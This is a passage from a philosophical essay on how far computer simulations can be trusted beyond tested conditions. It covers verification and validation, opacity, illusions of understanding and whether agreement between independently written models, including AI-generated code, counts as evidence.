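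At two tonnes, both parts of the original beam's sag double, and the simulation is still right. But if she uses it for a beam twice as long, again with one tonne, it overstates the sag. The sag from bending grows eightfold and the sag from the clamp only fourfold, so the real total is 640 + 80 = 720 millimetres, while the simulation gives 800. For a beam half as long, it understates the sag, giving 12.5 millimetres when the real total is 10 + 5 = 15.

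Measuring the tilt at the clamp would reveal this, but more measurements of the original beam's tip wouldn't, however accurate. Checking intermediate quantities as well as the final answer is useful, particularly when the modellers calibrated the final answer.

### Can a model of the real world be verified?

Oreskes and colleagues argue that a simulation can't justify a belief about untested conditions. They wrote when the United States was considering a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and scientists and agencies regularly described groundwater simulations as verified or validated. Oreskes and colleagues use "verify" to mean "establish as true", a stronger sense than that of engineers, who use it to mean checking that a program solves its equations correctly.

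They argue that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where nothing outside it can interfere. For example, someone who promises to stay home if it rains may still go out because of a death in the family. Simulations of nature are always open, because their inputs are incomplete and even the measurements rest on assumptions. A match between a model's output and observations doesn't prove the model true either, since different models can give the same output and errors can cancel. Matches can only *confirm* the model to some degree, which increases with their number and variety.

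The general argument gives the engineer no reason to trust her prediction for two tonnes less than her prediction for one. She can't prove that two tonnes will make the beam sag 204 millimetres, but she also can't prove that one tonne will make it sag 100 millimetres again tomorrow, since the clamp might have rusted. Oreskes and colleagues accept this, and say that no general claim about nature can ever be certain.

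Their more specific points do give her a reason. The soft steel and rigid clamp show how a wrong model can match the data. They also note that errors too small to notice in the available record can grow large over longer periods. If the beam sags by an extra hundredth of a millimetre a year, ten years of measurements accurate to 2 millimetres won't show it. Over ten thousand years, the kind of period that matters for nuclear waste, the extra sag comes to 100 millimetres.

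They also object to the word "validated". *Ground-water models* (1993) warned that calling a model validated misleads the public, who take it to mean that the model is correct. The National Research Council later concluded that nobody can justify simply declaring a model "validated", and that a proper statement should specify the quantity, the accuracy and the range of conditions. The engineer could then defend the claim that her model predicts the sag of this beam to within 8 millimetres at one tonne, but that claim doesn't cover two tonnes.

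### Where a simulation's credibility comes from

The philosopher Eric Winsberg starts from the fact that scientists use simulations mostly where data are scarce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls reasoning from simulations *downward* because it often starts from established theory, *motley* because it also depends on approximations, programming tricks and calibration, and *autonomous* because scientists can't justify the results entirely by comparing them with observations. On his account, modelling techniques gain credibility through long use, much as laboratory instruments do.

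This fits the beam quite well. Engineers have relied on the same beam theory for generations, which is a better reason to believe the figure of 204 millimetres than the single comparison at one tonne. But their experience supports the theory only for steel that stays springy, so the engineer still needs the strips for steel that yields.

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, point out that a model can have all three of Winsberg's features and still be untrustworthy. Their example is a family of economic models of business cycles, which also start from theory and use many approximations. They report Winsberg's reply that he meant the features as facts a theory of simulation has to explain, not as grounds for trust. Nguyen objects that neural networks can predict well without starting from theory. They can, but they learn from large amounts of data, and someone predicting an untested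 condition has no data on it.

Parker adds that how good a simulation needs to be depends on what it is for. Detailed numerical predictions may call for stricter standards than conclusions about general behaviour. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg (2008) therefore treat measuring the mismatch between a model and the data as a separate problem from deciding whether the model is good enough for its purpose. If the engineer only needs the tip to stay clear of a shelf half a metre below, the simulation may be adequate even at two tonnes, because the tip of the yielding beam would clear the shelf too. If she is mounting a telescope on the beam and can tolerate an error of only 1 millimetre, the simulation isn't accurate enough even at one tonne. A margin larger than any plausible error can therefore justify relying on an extrapolation that would otherwise be reckless.

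Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, argues that the output of a simulation can be evidence, even though a program only works out what its assumptions imply. Parker calls it *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence that other evidence supports a claim. When a reliable pathologist tells a patient that a tumour is harmless, the patient gets evidence that medical evidence for this exists, even if he never sees it and couldn't interpret it. Similarly, a good weather forecast of a hot day is evidence that earlier observations of the atmosphere point to one.

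If the simulation is reliable for that load, someone who knows nothing about the beam can therefore learn something from the figure of 204 millimetres. The engineer supplied the stiffness, the dimensions and the theory, so she learns only what they imply. That can be very useful, because people can't see all the consequences of what they know. But if her assumptions don't support a belief about yielding steel, running the program won't either.

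Parker's account also requires the simulation to be reliable for the use in question. Weather forecasters can check this because they find out every day whether they were right. According to the National Research Council, 90 per cent of next-day high temperatures in Norman, Oklahoma, fell within 6 degrees Fahrenheit of the official forecast, compared with within 14 degrees for a forecast that simply assumed tomorrow would be like today. Parker says that such favourable cases are not the norm in science. Scientists often lack the data to test their simulations directly, because the system is remote or the question concerns conditions quite different from any that have occurred.

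### Is any of this new?

Frigg and Reiss think that simulation raises few, if any, new philosophical problems. They think verification, which is mathematics, should be kept separate from validation, which applies equally to models that people solve with pencil and paper. Studying one thing to learn about another is not new either. Researchers test drugs on small groups of patients and put scale models of wings in wind tunnels, and they always need a further argument to apply the results to other patients or full-size wings.

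The beam example supports this view. The engineer could have calculated 204 millimetres by hand, and she would have had the same doubts about yielding steel. The use of a computer is therefore no reason to trust or distrust an extrapolation.

Frigg and Reiss concede one difficulty, which they trace to an older puzzle named after the physicist Pierre Duhem. When a simulation fails to match the data, it can be hard to tell whether the fault lies in the equations or in the calculation. When it does match, errors in the two may have cancelled. Frigg and Reiss agree that this makes it riskier to extend a simulation to new conditions than to extend a model that people can solve exactly. The engineer can avoid the problem for the beam because the exact solution lets her check the calculation separately. A simulation of a whole reactor in a severe accident has no exact solution to check against,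 so its users can't easily tell whether it matched past experiments because it was right or because its errors cancelled under those conditions.

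## What does understanding add to accurate simulation?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. They had good reason to trust it because it had worked for many patients, and new patients were much like earlier ones. People who use simulations could similarly argue that if a program has matched every measurement so far, it may not matter whether anyone knows why.

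Some philosophers think people can trust a simulation while understanding very little of how it works. They start from the fact that nobody can follow everything a large program does. Their argument is weaker for an untested system, because the new case isn't much like the earlier ones.

### Trusting a process nobody can follow

In the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. Almost every process is opaque to somebody in this sense. Humphreys therefore added *essential* opacity, for cases where people can't know all those elements, even with training, because of the kind of creature they are.

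*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) describes two ways this happens. The computer may produce and discard its steps too fast for anyone to see them, or someone may have a record of every step but not enough time to check them all. Simulating a heat shield divided into 35 layers over 700 time steps involves about 25,000 temperature updates. A person checking one update a minute could finish in ten working weeks. With a billion cells and a million time steps, checking at the same rate and for the same weekly hours would take about eight billion years.

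Julian Newman, whose argument Durán and Formanek discuss, blames the programmers. He thinks well-built software comes in modules that people can inspect and correct one at a time, so that opacity is a symptom of sloppy work. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates opacity of its own, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one level from people working at another. Someone coding the heat equation shouldn't have to think about how the machine stores a number. Both sides have a point. Modules make mistakes easier to find, but they don't shorten the eight billion years. (Neural networks are harder still, since nobody wrote their rules by hand.)

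Testing the program instead of reading it also has limits. A program with 30 either-or choices in a row has over a billion possible paths, which a computer could test in about 12 days at a thousand paths a second. With 60 choices, testing every path would take more than 36 million years. Testers could try a sample of the paths, but the philosophers John Symons and Jack Horner argue that the usual statistics of sampling may not apply. Errors in software aren't scattered at random, so finding none in a sample is only weak evidence that the untested paths have none.

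### Is a good record enough?

Durán and Formanek accept that most scientific computing is opaque in Humphreys' strong sense, but think people can still be justified in believing the results. They call their view *computational reliabilism*. It adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

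Goldman doesn't ask the believer to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do, since otherwise it would be hard to see why scientists bother to check their simulations. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- verification and validation
- robustness, meaning that differently built models give the same result
- a history of successes and failures with the techniques involved
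- expert knowledge, which guides the choice of assumptions and the range of results that people will accept

They regard verification and validation as stronger than expert knowledge because mathematics supports them, while an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. They don't try to measure how much weight each source deserves, and they accept that the ranking can change. They say expert knowledge counts for more than validation in climate science because data are scarce.

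This ranking is awkward for untested systems, because nobody can validate a simulation under the conditions that matter most. People then have to rely more on the other sources, which can also be unreliable. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which begins by placing people at random. If the random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the result, however good the rest of the program is. Each source therefore needs further justification, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

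Other philosophers would ask for even less. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms, and separately Claus Beisbart, have argued that people may rely on simulations in much the way they rely on their eyes or on the word of a competent colleague. Symons and Alvarado (2019) reject this in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*. They think trust should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. In their view, a device isn't reliable just because the methods that went into it are. Arithmetic is reliable, for example, but that doesn't show that a particular accountant's sums are right. Large simulations are also often new, or new combinations of old parts, so they have no track record.

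Durán and Formanek can answer much of this, since evidence, engineering and theory all appear in their four sources. A later objection from Alvarado is harder for them to answer. He argues that anyone judging a technical device needs to know how it fails and where its errors come from, which a success rate doesn't show.

Reliabilists say that a process that was reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one. For untested systems, though, the main difficulty is deciding which situations are similar. Suppose a simulation has made 500 predictions, all correct. By the rule for clean runs, its error rate is probably below 0.6 per cent, provided the next case is of the same kind as the 500. The number of successes doesn't show whether it is, so somebody has to judge, and to do that they need some idea of what the results depend on.

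### Understanding as an ability

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability, not an experience. People who understand something can make correct inferences about it. They may show this by controlling it, predicting what it will do, or, as is usually required in science, explaining it to others. Understanding comes in degrees. A mechanic who can repair ten kinds of breakdown understands the engine better than one who can repair two.

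Ylikoski takes his account of explanation from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. This requires more than accurate prediction. Someone who knows only that a barometer's needle falls before a storm can forecast storms quite well. But if she thinks the needle causes the weather, she will expect holding it up to prevent the storm, so her forecast will be wrong if somebody intervenes in this way.

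Running a system under new conditions is often an intervention of this sort, so understanding matters more for predictions outside the tested range than for those inside it, where the forecaster can rely on the barometer.

Henk de Regt puts more weight on skill. He holds that scientists understand a theory when they can use it to build suitable models of real things, and that explanation depends on this skill. In *Simulation and Understanding in the Study of Weather and Climate*, Parker uses early weather science to show what happens without it. By 1904 Vilhelm Bjerknes had set out the equations for calculating tomorrow's weather from today's. Lewis Fry Richardson later spent more than a month working out a six-hour forecast for a small region by hand, and the result was wildly unrealistic. Meteorologists believed the theory but could do little with it until computers arrived.

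Parker distinguishes between explaining why a particular weather event occurred and understanding a complicated system well enough to answer new questions about it. Meteorologists want both, and she gives several examples of simulation helping with each. It is hard to get instruments inside a supercell, a severe rotating thunderstorm, but a simulated one has a value for every quantity at every point. In the 1980s, researchers studying simulated supercells developed an explanation for why these storms tend to drift to the right of the prevailing wind. They treated such explanations as plausible guesses until observers could check them against real storms.

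Simulations also let people remove a cause and see what changes. When climate scientists ran their models with the twentieth century's changes in sunlight and volcanic dust but held human influences fixed, the models didn't produce the warming that thermometers recorded after 1950. When the scientists included the human influences, the models roughly reproduced it. Nobody could run this experiment on the real atmosphere. Parker adds that how far we can trust the result depends on whether the models represent the important processes well enough and whether the scientists have left out some other cause.

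But accurate simulation doesn't automatically bring this kind of understanding. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz imagined a perfect numerical simulation of a hurricane and thought people could still reasonably ask why the hurricane had formed. They already knew, before running the program, that the laws of physics required it given the starting conditions. In 2005 the climate scientist Isaac Held complained of a growing gap between what his colleagues could simulate and what they understood. He wanted them to study families of simpler models, as biologists study bacteria and fruit flies on the way to understanding people.

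Johannes Lenhard is more relaxed about opaque programs. He suggests that scientists can gain a practical kind of understanding by experimenting on a model until they can steer its behaviour, even if they can't follow its inner workings. Pilots learn somewhat like this in flight simulators. But people who learn to steer a simulation learn what the simulation depends on, and they still need measurements to find out whether the real system depends on the same things.

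### Three ways it can help

Take a diesel generator that has to start at −40 degrees if a remote hospital loses power. It has started 500 times, but never below −10. The engineers have a simulation that matches how long the starter motor took each time, using a "drag factor" they adjusted to make it fit.

An engineer who knows that oil thickens in the cold, and that thick oil makes the engine hard to turn, can see that most of those 500 starts hardly matter. Twenty starts at −35 by a different generator using the same oil would be better evidence. Without that knowledge, she might reasonably prefer the 500 because they came from the right machine. Understanding helps her pick out the relevant past cases, which is what the reliabilist needed.

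Understanding the generator also helps her think of ways it could fail. Diesel fuel contains wax, which forms crystals in the cold and can block the filter. In warm weather the wax stays dissolved and does nothing, so none of the 500 starts could have shown any sign of the problem, and a simulation that left out wax would still match them all. But once she has thought of it, she can put a jar of the fuel in a freezer and see whether crystals form.

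Third, understanding lets her replace an adjustable factor with measured physics. The engineers chose the drag factor to fit starts above −10, so they have little reason to expect it to be right at −40. She can instead chill oil to −40, measure its thickness, and use that value in the program. The most famous case of this kind in the American weapons programme is the "energy balance" problem, a mismatch between calculations and nuclear tests that designers had long covered with adjustments.

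Replacing the drag factor may make the simulation fit worse. Suppose that with the measured oil the program predicts warm starts 20 per cent faster than the real ones. Then the factor must have been compensating for something else, such as a battery weaker than labelled. The program is now less accurate over the tested range, but the engineer is better off because she knows to test the battery, and batteries also weaken in the cold.

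She can do all this without following the program's individual steps. A calculation is opaque to someone who can't follow its steps, but that person can still understand much of what the generator's behaviour depends on. Durán and Formanek are right that nobody should have to survey a billion updates before trusting a result, but this doesn't show that people can do without knowing about oil and wax.

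### The generator in numbers

How much should any of this change the engineer's confidence? Call H the hypothesis that the model captures what governs starting at −40, and say she gives H a probability of 0.5. If H is true, she thinks the generator will start with probability 0.98, because the model predicts a comfortable margin. If H is false, she puts it at 0.6. (All these numbers are invented.) Her overall confidence is then:

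0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.79

She now uses the model to predict how hard it will be to turn the oil pump at −40, writes the figure down, and puts the pump in a freezer. If H is true, she expects the prediction to come out right with probability 0.9. If H is false, it might still come out right by luck, with probability 0.3. When it does come out right, Bayes' rule gives:

P(H) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

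Her confidence in the generator rises to 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.6, or about 0.89.

If she had tuned the model to match the pump, as with the beam's stiffness, both likelihoods would be 0.9 and her confidence would not change. If the advance prediction had been wrong, the likelihoods would be 0.1 and 0.7, and her confidence would fall.

| What happens | Chance of it if H is true | Chance of it if H is false | P(H) afterwards | Confidence that the generator starts |
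|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Advance prediction comes out right | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Match after tuning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Advance prediction comes out wrong | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.65 |

Before the freezer test, she should give the prediction a 60 per cent chance of being right and a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. Her average confidence after the test would then be 0.6 × 0.885 + 0.4 × 0.6475 = 0.79, the same as before it. Under Bayes' rule this average always equals the starting confidence, so a team can't plan to become more confident by doing research. If they are sure in advance that a study will raise their confidence, either they should be more confident already or the study isn't a real test.

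The gain depends heavily on the 0.3. If most wrong models would also get the pump right, say with probability 0.8, a correct prediction raises her confidence only from 0.79 to 0.80. So she needs a test that a wrong model would probably fail, and to choose one she has to know something about the wrong models. The 0.6 is even harder to defend, because it describes how the generator behaves if she is mistaken about how it works.

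Better understanding can also lower her confidence in the generator while raising her confidence in the model. Suppose the pump prediction comes out right, so the probability of H rises to 0.75, but the measurements also show that the oil is thicker than she assumed. With the new value, the model predicts that the starter motor will be barely strong enough. If H is true, the probability that the generator starts is now 0.7 instead of 0.98. Her confidence becomes 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.6, or about 0.68, which is lower than when she understood less, and the hospital should buy a second generator.

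### The feeling of understanding

All this assumes that the engineer knows how much she understands, but people are bad at judging this. According to Ylikoski, the sense of understanding is a useful signal of when to stop looking for more information, but it is fallible. People can have the feeling without the ability, or vice versa.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including zippers and can openers. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for each of four of these and rated themselves again. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's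 explanation, giving more ratings along the way.

Participants' ratings of what they had known at the start fell sharply as they went on, and many were shocked by their own ignorance. People overestimate how well they can explain things like zippers, which Rozenblit and Keil called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as capital cities, film plots and how to cook pasta.

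The philosopher J. D. Trout went further, arguing that people are overconfident in general, that this makes the sense of understanding highly unreliable, and that philosophers of science should give up the notion of understanding. Ylikoski thinks this goes too far. Some psychologists have disputed the evidence for a general overconfidence bias, and Trout cited no studies of explanation specifically. Rozenblit and Keil's result doesn't depend on a general bias, and it isn't a reason to give up the notion of understanding if understanding is an ability that people can test.

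Keil suggested four causes of the illusion, and users of simulations seem exposed to all of them:

- People confuse what they can see in front of them with what they know. A simulation can show the inside of a storm or an engine in colour, from any angle.
- They grasp what a part is for and assume they know how it does it. An engineer may know that one module handles friction and have no idea what is in it.
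- Explanations have no obvious end point, so it is hard to tell when one is complete.
- People seldom have to give explanations, so they seldom find out that they can't.

A recent paper, *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, discusses a similar confusion. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, and people who can operate a device may mistake that for knowledge of its mechanism. Skilled users of a simulation can probably do the same. They know how to set it up, which options give stable results and what the output normally looks like, but all of this is knowledge of how to operate the program.

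### Do experts escape it?

Researchers have reported the illusion in expert adults as well as novices, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*. But a zipper is very different from a reactor code, and specialists may judge their own understanding more accurately within their speciality. Ylikoski expects the illusion to be common in science and offers three reasons, as hypotheses rather than findings. First, participants in the experiments could compare their answers with an expert's, whereas scientists at the edge of a field have no such answer. Second, journals give detailed rules for presenting methods and data but none for presenting explanations. Third, scientists depend on colleagues in other fields, whose understanding they can't feel and aren't competent to test, so they rely on reputation.

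Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, is less pessimistic about shared knowledge. He argues that people's rough frameworks of expectation are useful, and that people have some ability to judge whom to rely on. This ability helps on a large project, where nobody understands the whole. But if the oil specialist and the battery specialist each assume the other has thought about the cold, both can feel that the team understands the generator even if neither has considered it.

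The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a related pattern, which he called the *certainty trough*, when he studied the guidance of nuclear missiles. The people who produced the accuracy figures knew their weak points and had doubts, as did opponents of the missiles. The people in between, who were committed to the programme and used the figures without having produced them, were the most certain. If this holds for simulations, the officials who read the summary will tend to be more certain than the people who wrote the code.

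In fieldwork that included architects, engineers and weapons designers, Sherry Turkle heard older professionals worry that colleagues who had grown up with simulation did not doubt it enough. In 2024, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett similarly warned that scientists who use AI tools may produce more results while understanding less.

Accurate simulation may make the problem worse. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists are especially likely to think they have a complete explanation when a mathematical or computer model fits the data well. Their best example is Isaac Newton, whom someone asked in the 1690s which of three bets was most likely to win: at least one six with six dice, at least two sixes with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that it was the first, and the chances are about 67, 62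 and 60 per cent.

He also gave an explanation in words, and it was wrong. He pictured the dice in groups of six and reasoned that getting a six in one group is easier than getting a six in each of two groups. But the second bet doesn't require a six in each group, because both sixes can fall in the same one. By his reasoning, the first bet would also be better with loaded dice, but if each die showed a six one time in four, the first bet would win 82 per cent of the time and the second 84 per cent. Nobody could have found this fault by checking his answer for fair dice. It shows only when someone applies the reasoning to different dice, which is the kind of change people make when they extrapolate.

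Shiffrin and colleagues also mention aircraft wings. Designers have mathematical models that work well, though experts disagree about whether anyone can fully explain them. Manufacturers test their designs in wind tunnels rather than rely on the models alone.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) doubts that scientists generally suffer from illusions of understanding just because their explanations are incomplete. A scientist who treats every explanation as provisional and keeps trying to refute it knows that it has gaps. Heck also sees formal models as a way to uncover illusions, whereas Shiffrin and colleagues think models strengthen them. Both could be right at different stages. Writing a model forces people to state their assumptions, and they often find that they can't. When the finished model fits the data well, they have less reason to keep looking for gaps.

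### Telling the two apart

The simplest check is to ask for an explanation. Mills and Keil report in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (2004) that adults recognise their illusion of understanding when they try to explain something. A project could ask each specialist to write down, without the program running, how the system gets from one stage to the next and what would stop it.

But a drop in someone's self-rating doesn't show where the gap is. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) reports three studies by Ethan Meyers and colleagues in which people who had tried to explain one thing said they knew less about quite different things. After explaining a zipper, for example, they gave lower ratings to their understanding of how snow forms. Explaining may simply make people more modest. To find the gaps, someone else has to read the explanation, preferably someone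 who knows the subject and is eager to find them.

What-if questions are a better check because the answers can be wrong. Before anyone runs the program or takes a measurement, the engineer writes down whether the result will go up or down if the oil is thinner, the battery older or the fuel warmer. Someone guessing on ten such questions would get eight or more right only about 5 per cent of the time. Heck recommends preregistration for a similar reason: researchers who record their predictions and plans in advance can't decide afterwards that they had expected the result.

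What her answers show depends on what they are checked against. If she correctly predicts what the program will do, she shows that she understands the program, which is worth knowing but is only Lenhard's kind of control. To show that she understands the generator, she has to predict measurements correctly, ideally ones that neither she nor the programmers had seen. The questions should also move toward the untested condition, because ten correct answers about warm starts would not reveal the wax.

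Colleagues can also test whether she knows how things go wrong, which Alvarado considers the more important kind of knowledge. They might plant an error in a copy of the program, or swap the battery for a weak one, and ask her to find the fault from the results. This applies Ylikoski's idea that people who understand something can repair it. Someone who has only learned what normal output looks like may notice that the results are abnormal but won't know where to look for the cause.

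A written record of answers is better evidence than how sure the team feels, at least until someone shows that people can be trained to match their sense of understanding to what they can do. Ylikoski knew of no studies on how to improve scientists' explanatory practices, and research on reading suggests that people don't easily learn to judge their own comprehension. For the hospital's generator, the record can cover the oil, the fuel, the battery and the starter motor at −40. It can't include a correct answer about whether the whole machine will start at −40, because nobody knows that yet.

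## Does agreement between separate simulations count as evidence?

The hospital could pay a second team to write its own simulation of the generator. If the second simulation also predicts a start at −40 degrees, most people would feel more confident. Durán and Formanek list this kind of agreement among their four sources of evidence for reliability. How much more confident the hospital should be depends on how likely the two teams were to make the same mistakes.

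Suppose each team's yes-or-no prediction is right 80 per cent of the time, and the engineer starts at even odds. One "yes" makes her 80 per cent confident. If the teams make mistakes independently, a second "yes" raises her confidence to 94 per cent. If the second team simply copied the first team's program, her confidence stays at 80 per cent. Suppose instead that both teams took the thickness of cold oil from the same table, and that whenever the first team is wrong, the second has an even chance of being wrong too. Two "yes" predictions then make her 87.5 per cent confident.

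Agreement is most convincing when the methods have little in common. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin used thirteen methods to work out Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. According to the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, people found their agreement persuasive because the methods had different possible sources of error, so it would have been an implausible coincidence for them all to give the same wrong number.

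### Ten models that count as two

For predictions of a quantity, such as a temperature, there is a simple formula for how much agreement is worth. Suppose n models are each typically wrong by 1 degree, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one model's error gives no hint of another's, and 1 means that they all make the same error. The variance of the error in their average is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent models it would be 1 divided by their number, so the group is worth as much as this many independent models:

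effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of ten models | Typical error of their average (degrees) | Typical spread between them (degrees) |
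|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

As the models' errors become more correlated, their predictions agree more closely but their average becomes less accurate. At a correlation of 0.9, the ten predictions differ by only about a third of a degree, yet their average is typically wrong by almost a whole degree. Someone who has only the predictions can see the spread but not the error, and if they use the spread to measure uncertainty, they will be most overconfident when the models share most of their errors.

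The formula also needs a value for ρ, the correlation between the simulations' errors, which nobody can measure under unobserved conditions. People can estimate it from past cases or from what they know about how the teams worked.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes their test of *N-version programming*, which runs separately written versions of a program and chooses the output by vote. They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program from the same specification to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

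Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each version, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every version on a million random cases. For each case, they compared the version's 241 outputs with those of a twenty-eighth program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed at once. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, gives the expected number of shared failures as about 127 if the programs had failed independently.

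About half the faults involved more than one version. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so having the same lecturer doesn't explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

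The experiment drew fierce criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students. They said that the programming had been casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

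In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their critics had counted identical faults without reporting how often versions failed together. Different faults can also make versions fail together, and many of the faults behind joint failures in the 1986 programs looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. The critics' specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the versions to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since studied 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own, and it also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. The reply is convincing on the narrow claim that nobody can assume independence. Knight and Leveson never claimed that other programs would show the same excess of joint failures.

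Mark Joseph, one of the former students, complained that Knight and Leveson counted versions as failing together even when their wrong outputs differed. Knight and Leveson reply that a voting system has still failed if most of its versions are wrong, since it can't deliver the right answer. That is fair for a missile system, but the objection matters more here than it did in the original dispute. Someone who uses agreement as evidence gets a warning when two programs give different wrong answers, and is misled only when the wrong answers match. The figure of 1,255 therefore overstates how often agreement would have misled anyone.

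Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programming tools instead of students. The tools produced 48 usable versions in three programming languages, and 27 never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, many versions used the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger than necessary.

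Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three versions and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. This is weaker support for using several versions than it seems, because one very bad version accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single version would have been about 173. Voting works well against one bad program but doesn't help when two of the three make the same mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

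The result also holds outside missile geometry. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three versions gave only 43 per cent of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five gave 44 per cent. When all the versions came from the same model, the figure was below 30 per cent.

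### Climate models and their relatives

All these experimenters had a reference program to compare the answers with. Scientists predicting the climate of the 2090s have no such reference, so they often look at whether their models agree. According to Lloyd, one survey of six leading climate journals found 118 articles since 1990 that relied on agreement between models to inspire confidence in their results.

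A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, typically 100 to 300 kilometres wide, and applies the laws of motion and heat to each. Clouds are much smaller than the boxes, so modellers represent them with a *parameterisation*, a small model that estimates their overall effect from the conditions in the box. Teams make different choices about clouds, the mixing of the oceans and many other things, and their models give different amounts of warming.

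Climate models are far from independent. In 2013 the climate scientist Reto Knutti and colleagues traced the ancestry of the models then in use. They found that most were closely tied to their own predecessors, and some shared code with models from other institutions. Even teams that write all their own code use the same physics, read the same journals and check their work against the same observations. The collection consists of whatever the world's modelling centres happened to build, and nobody selected it to cover the range of reasonable assumptions.

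In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker asks when agreement between models would show that a prediction is likely to be true, that scientists should be considerably more confident in it, or that their claim to have evidence for it is more secure. She finds that today's climate models don't meet the conditions for any of the three when they agree on interesting predictions about the future. For example, the models may all leave out the same relevant process or simplify it in the same doubtful way.

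In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, the philosopher Corey Dethier thinks this blames the models for a problem with the questions. For example, the claim might be that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. He argues that if every model gives a figure in that range, this supports the claim against its denial, provided that each model is at least slightly more likely to give such a figure when the claim is true, and that the models don't share too much error.

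The example of the two generator teams shows how weak these conditions are. If the teams were independent, their matching predictions would multiply the odds of a start by 16. Sharing an oil table reduces this to 7, which is still a lot of support. But two copies of one program would also pass Dethier's test, because together they multiply the odds by 4, even though all of that support comes from the first copy. His argument shows that a group of similar models can support a claim, but an engineer deciding whether to pay for a second simulation needs to know how much support it would add.

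Dethier's other point applies even to independent models. If all the models project warming of between 2.5 and 4 degrees, their results fall within the range 1.5 to 4.5 and also within the range 2 to 5, so their agreement gives no reason to prefer either range. Many current questions in climate science are about which range is best, and for those, looking at the figures themselves is more useful than asking whether the models agree.

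### When varied models share a cause

Lloyd defends using agreement for a different purpose, to establish causes. Like the climate simulations described earlier, the ones she discusses reproduce twentieth-century warming only when they include human influences. The 14 models that reproduce it all include greenhouse gases but treat clouds, oceans and pollution differently, so the result seems to depend on the greenhouse gases rather than on any one of those treatments.

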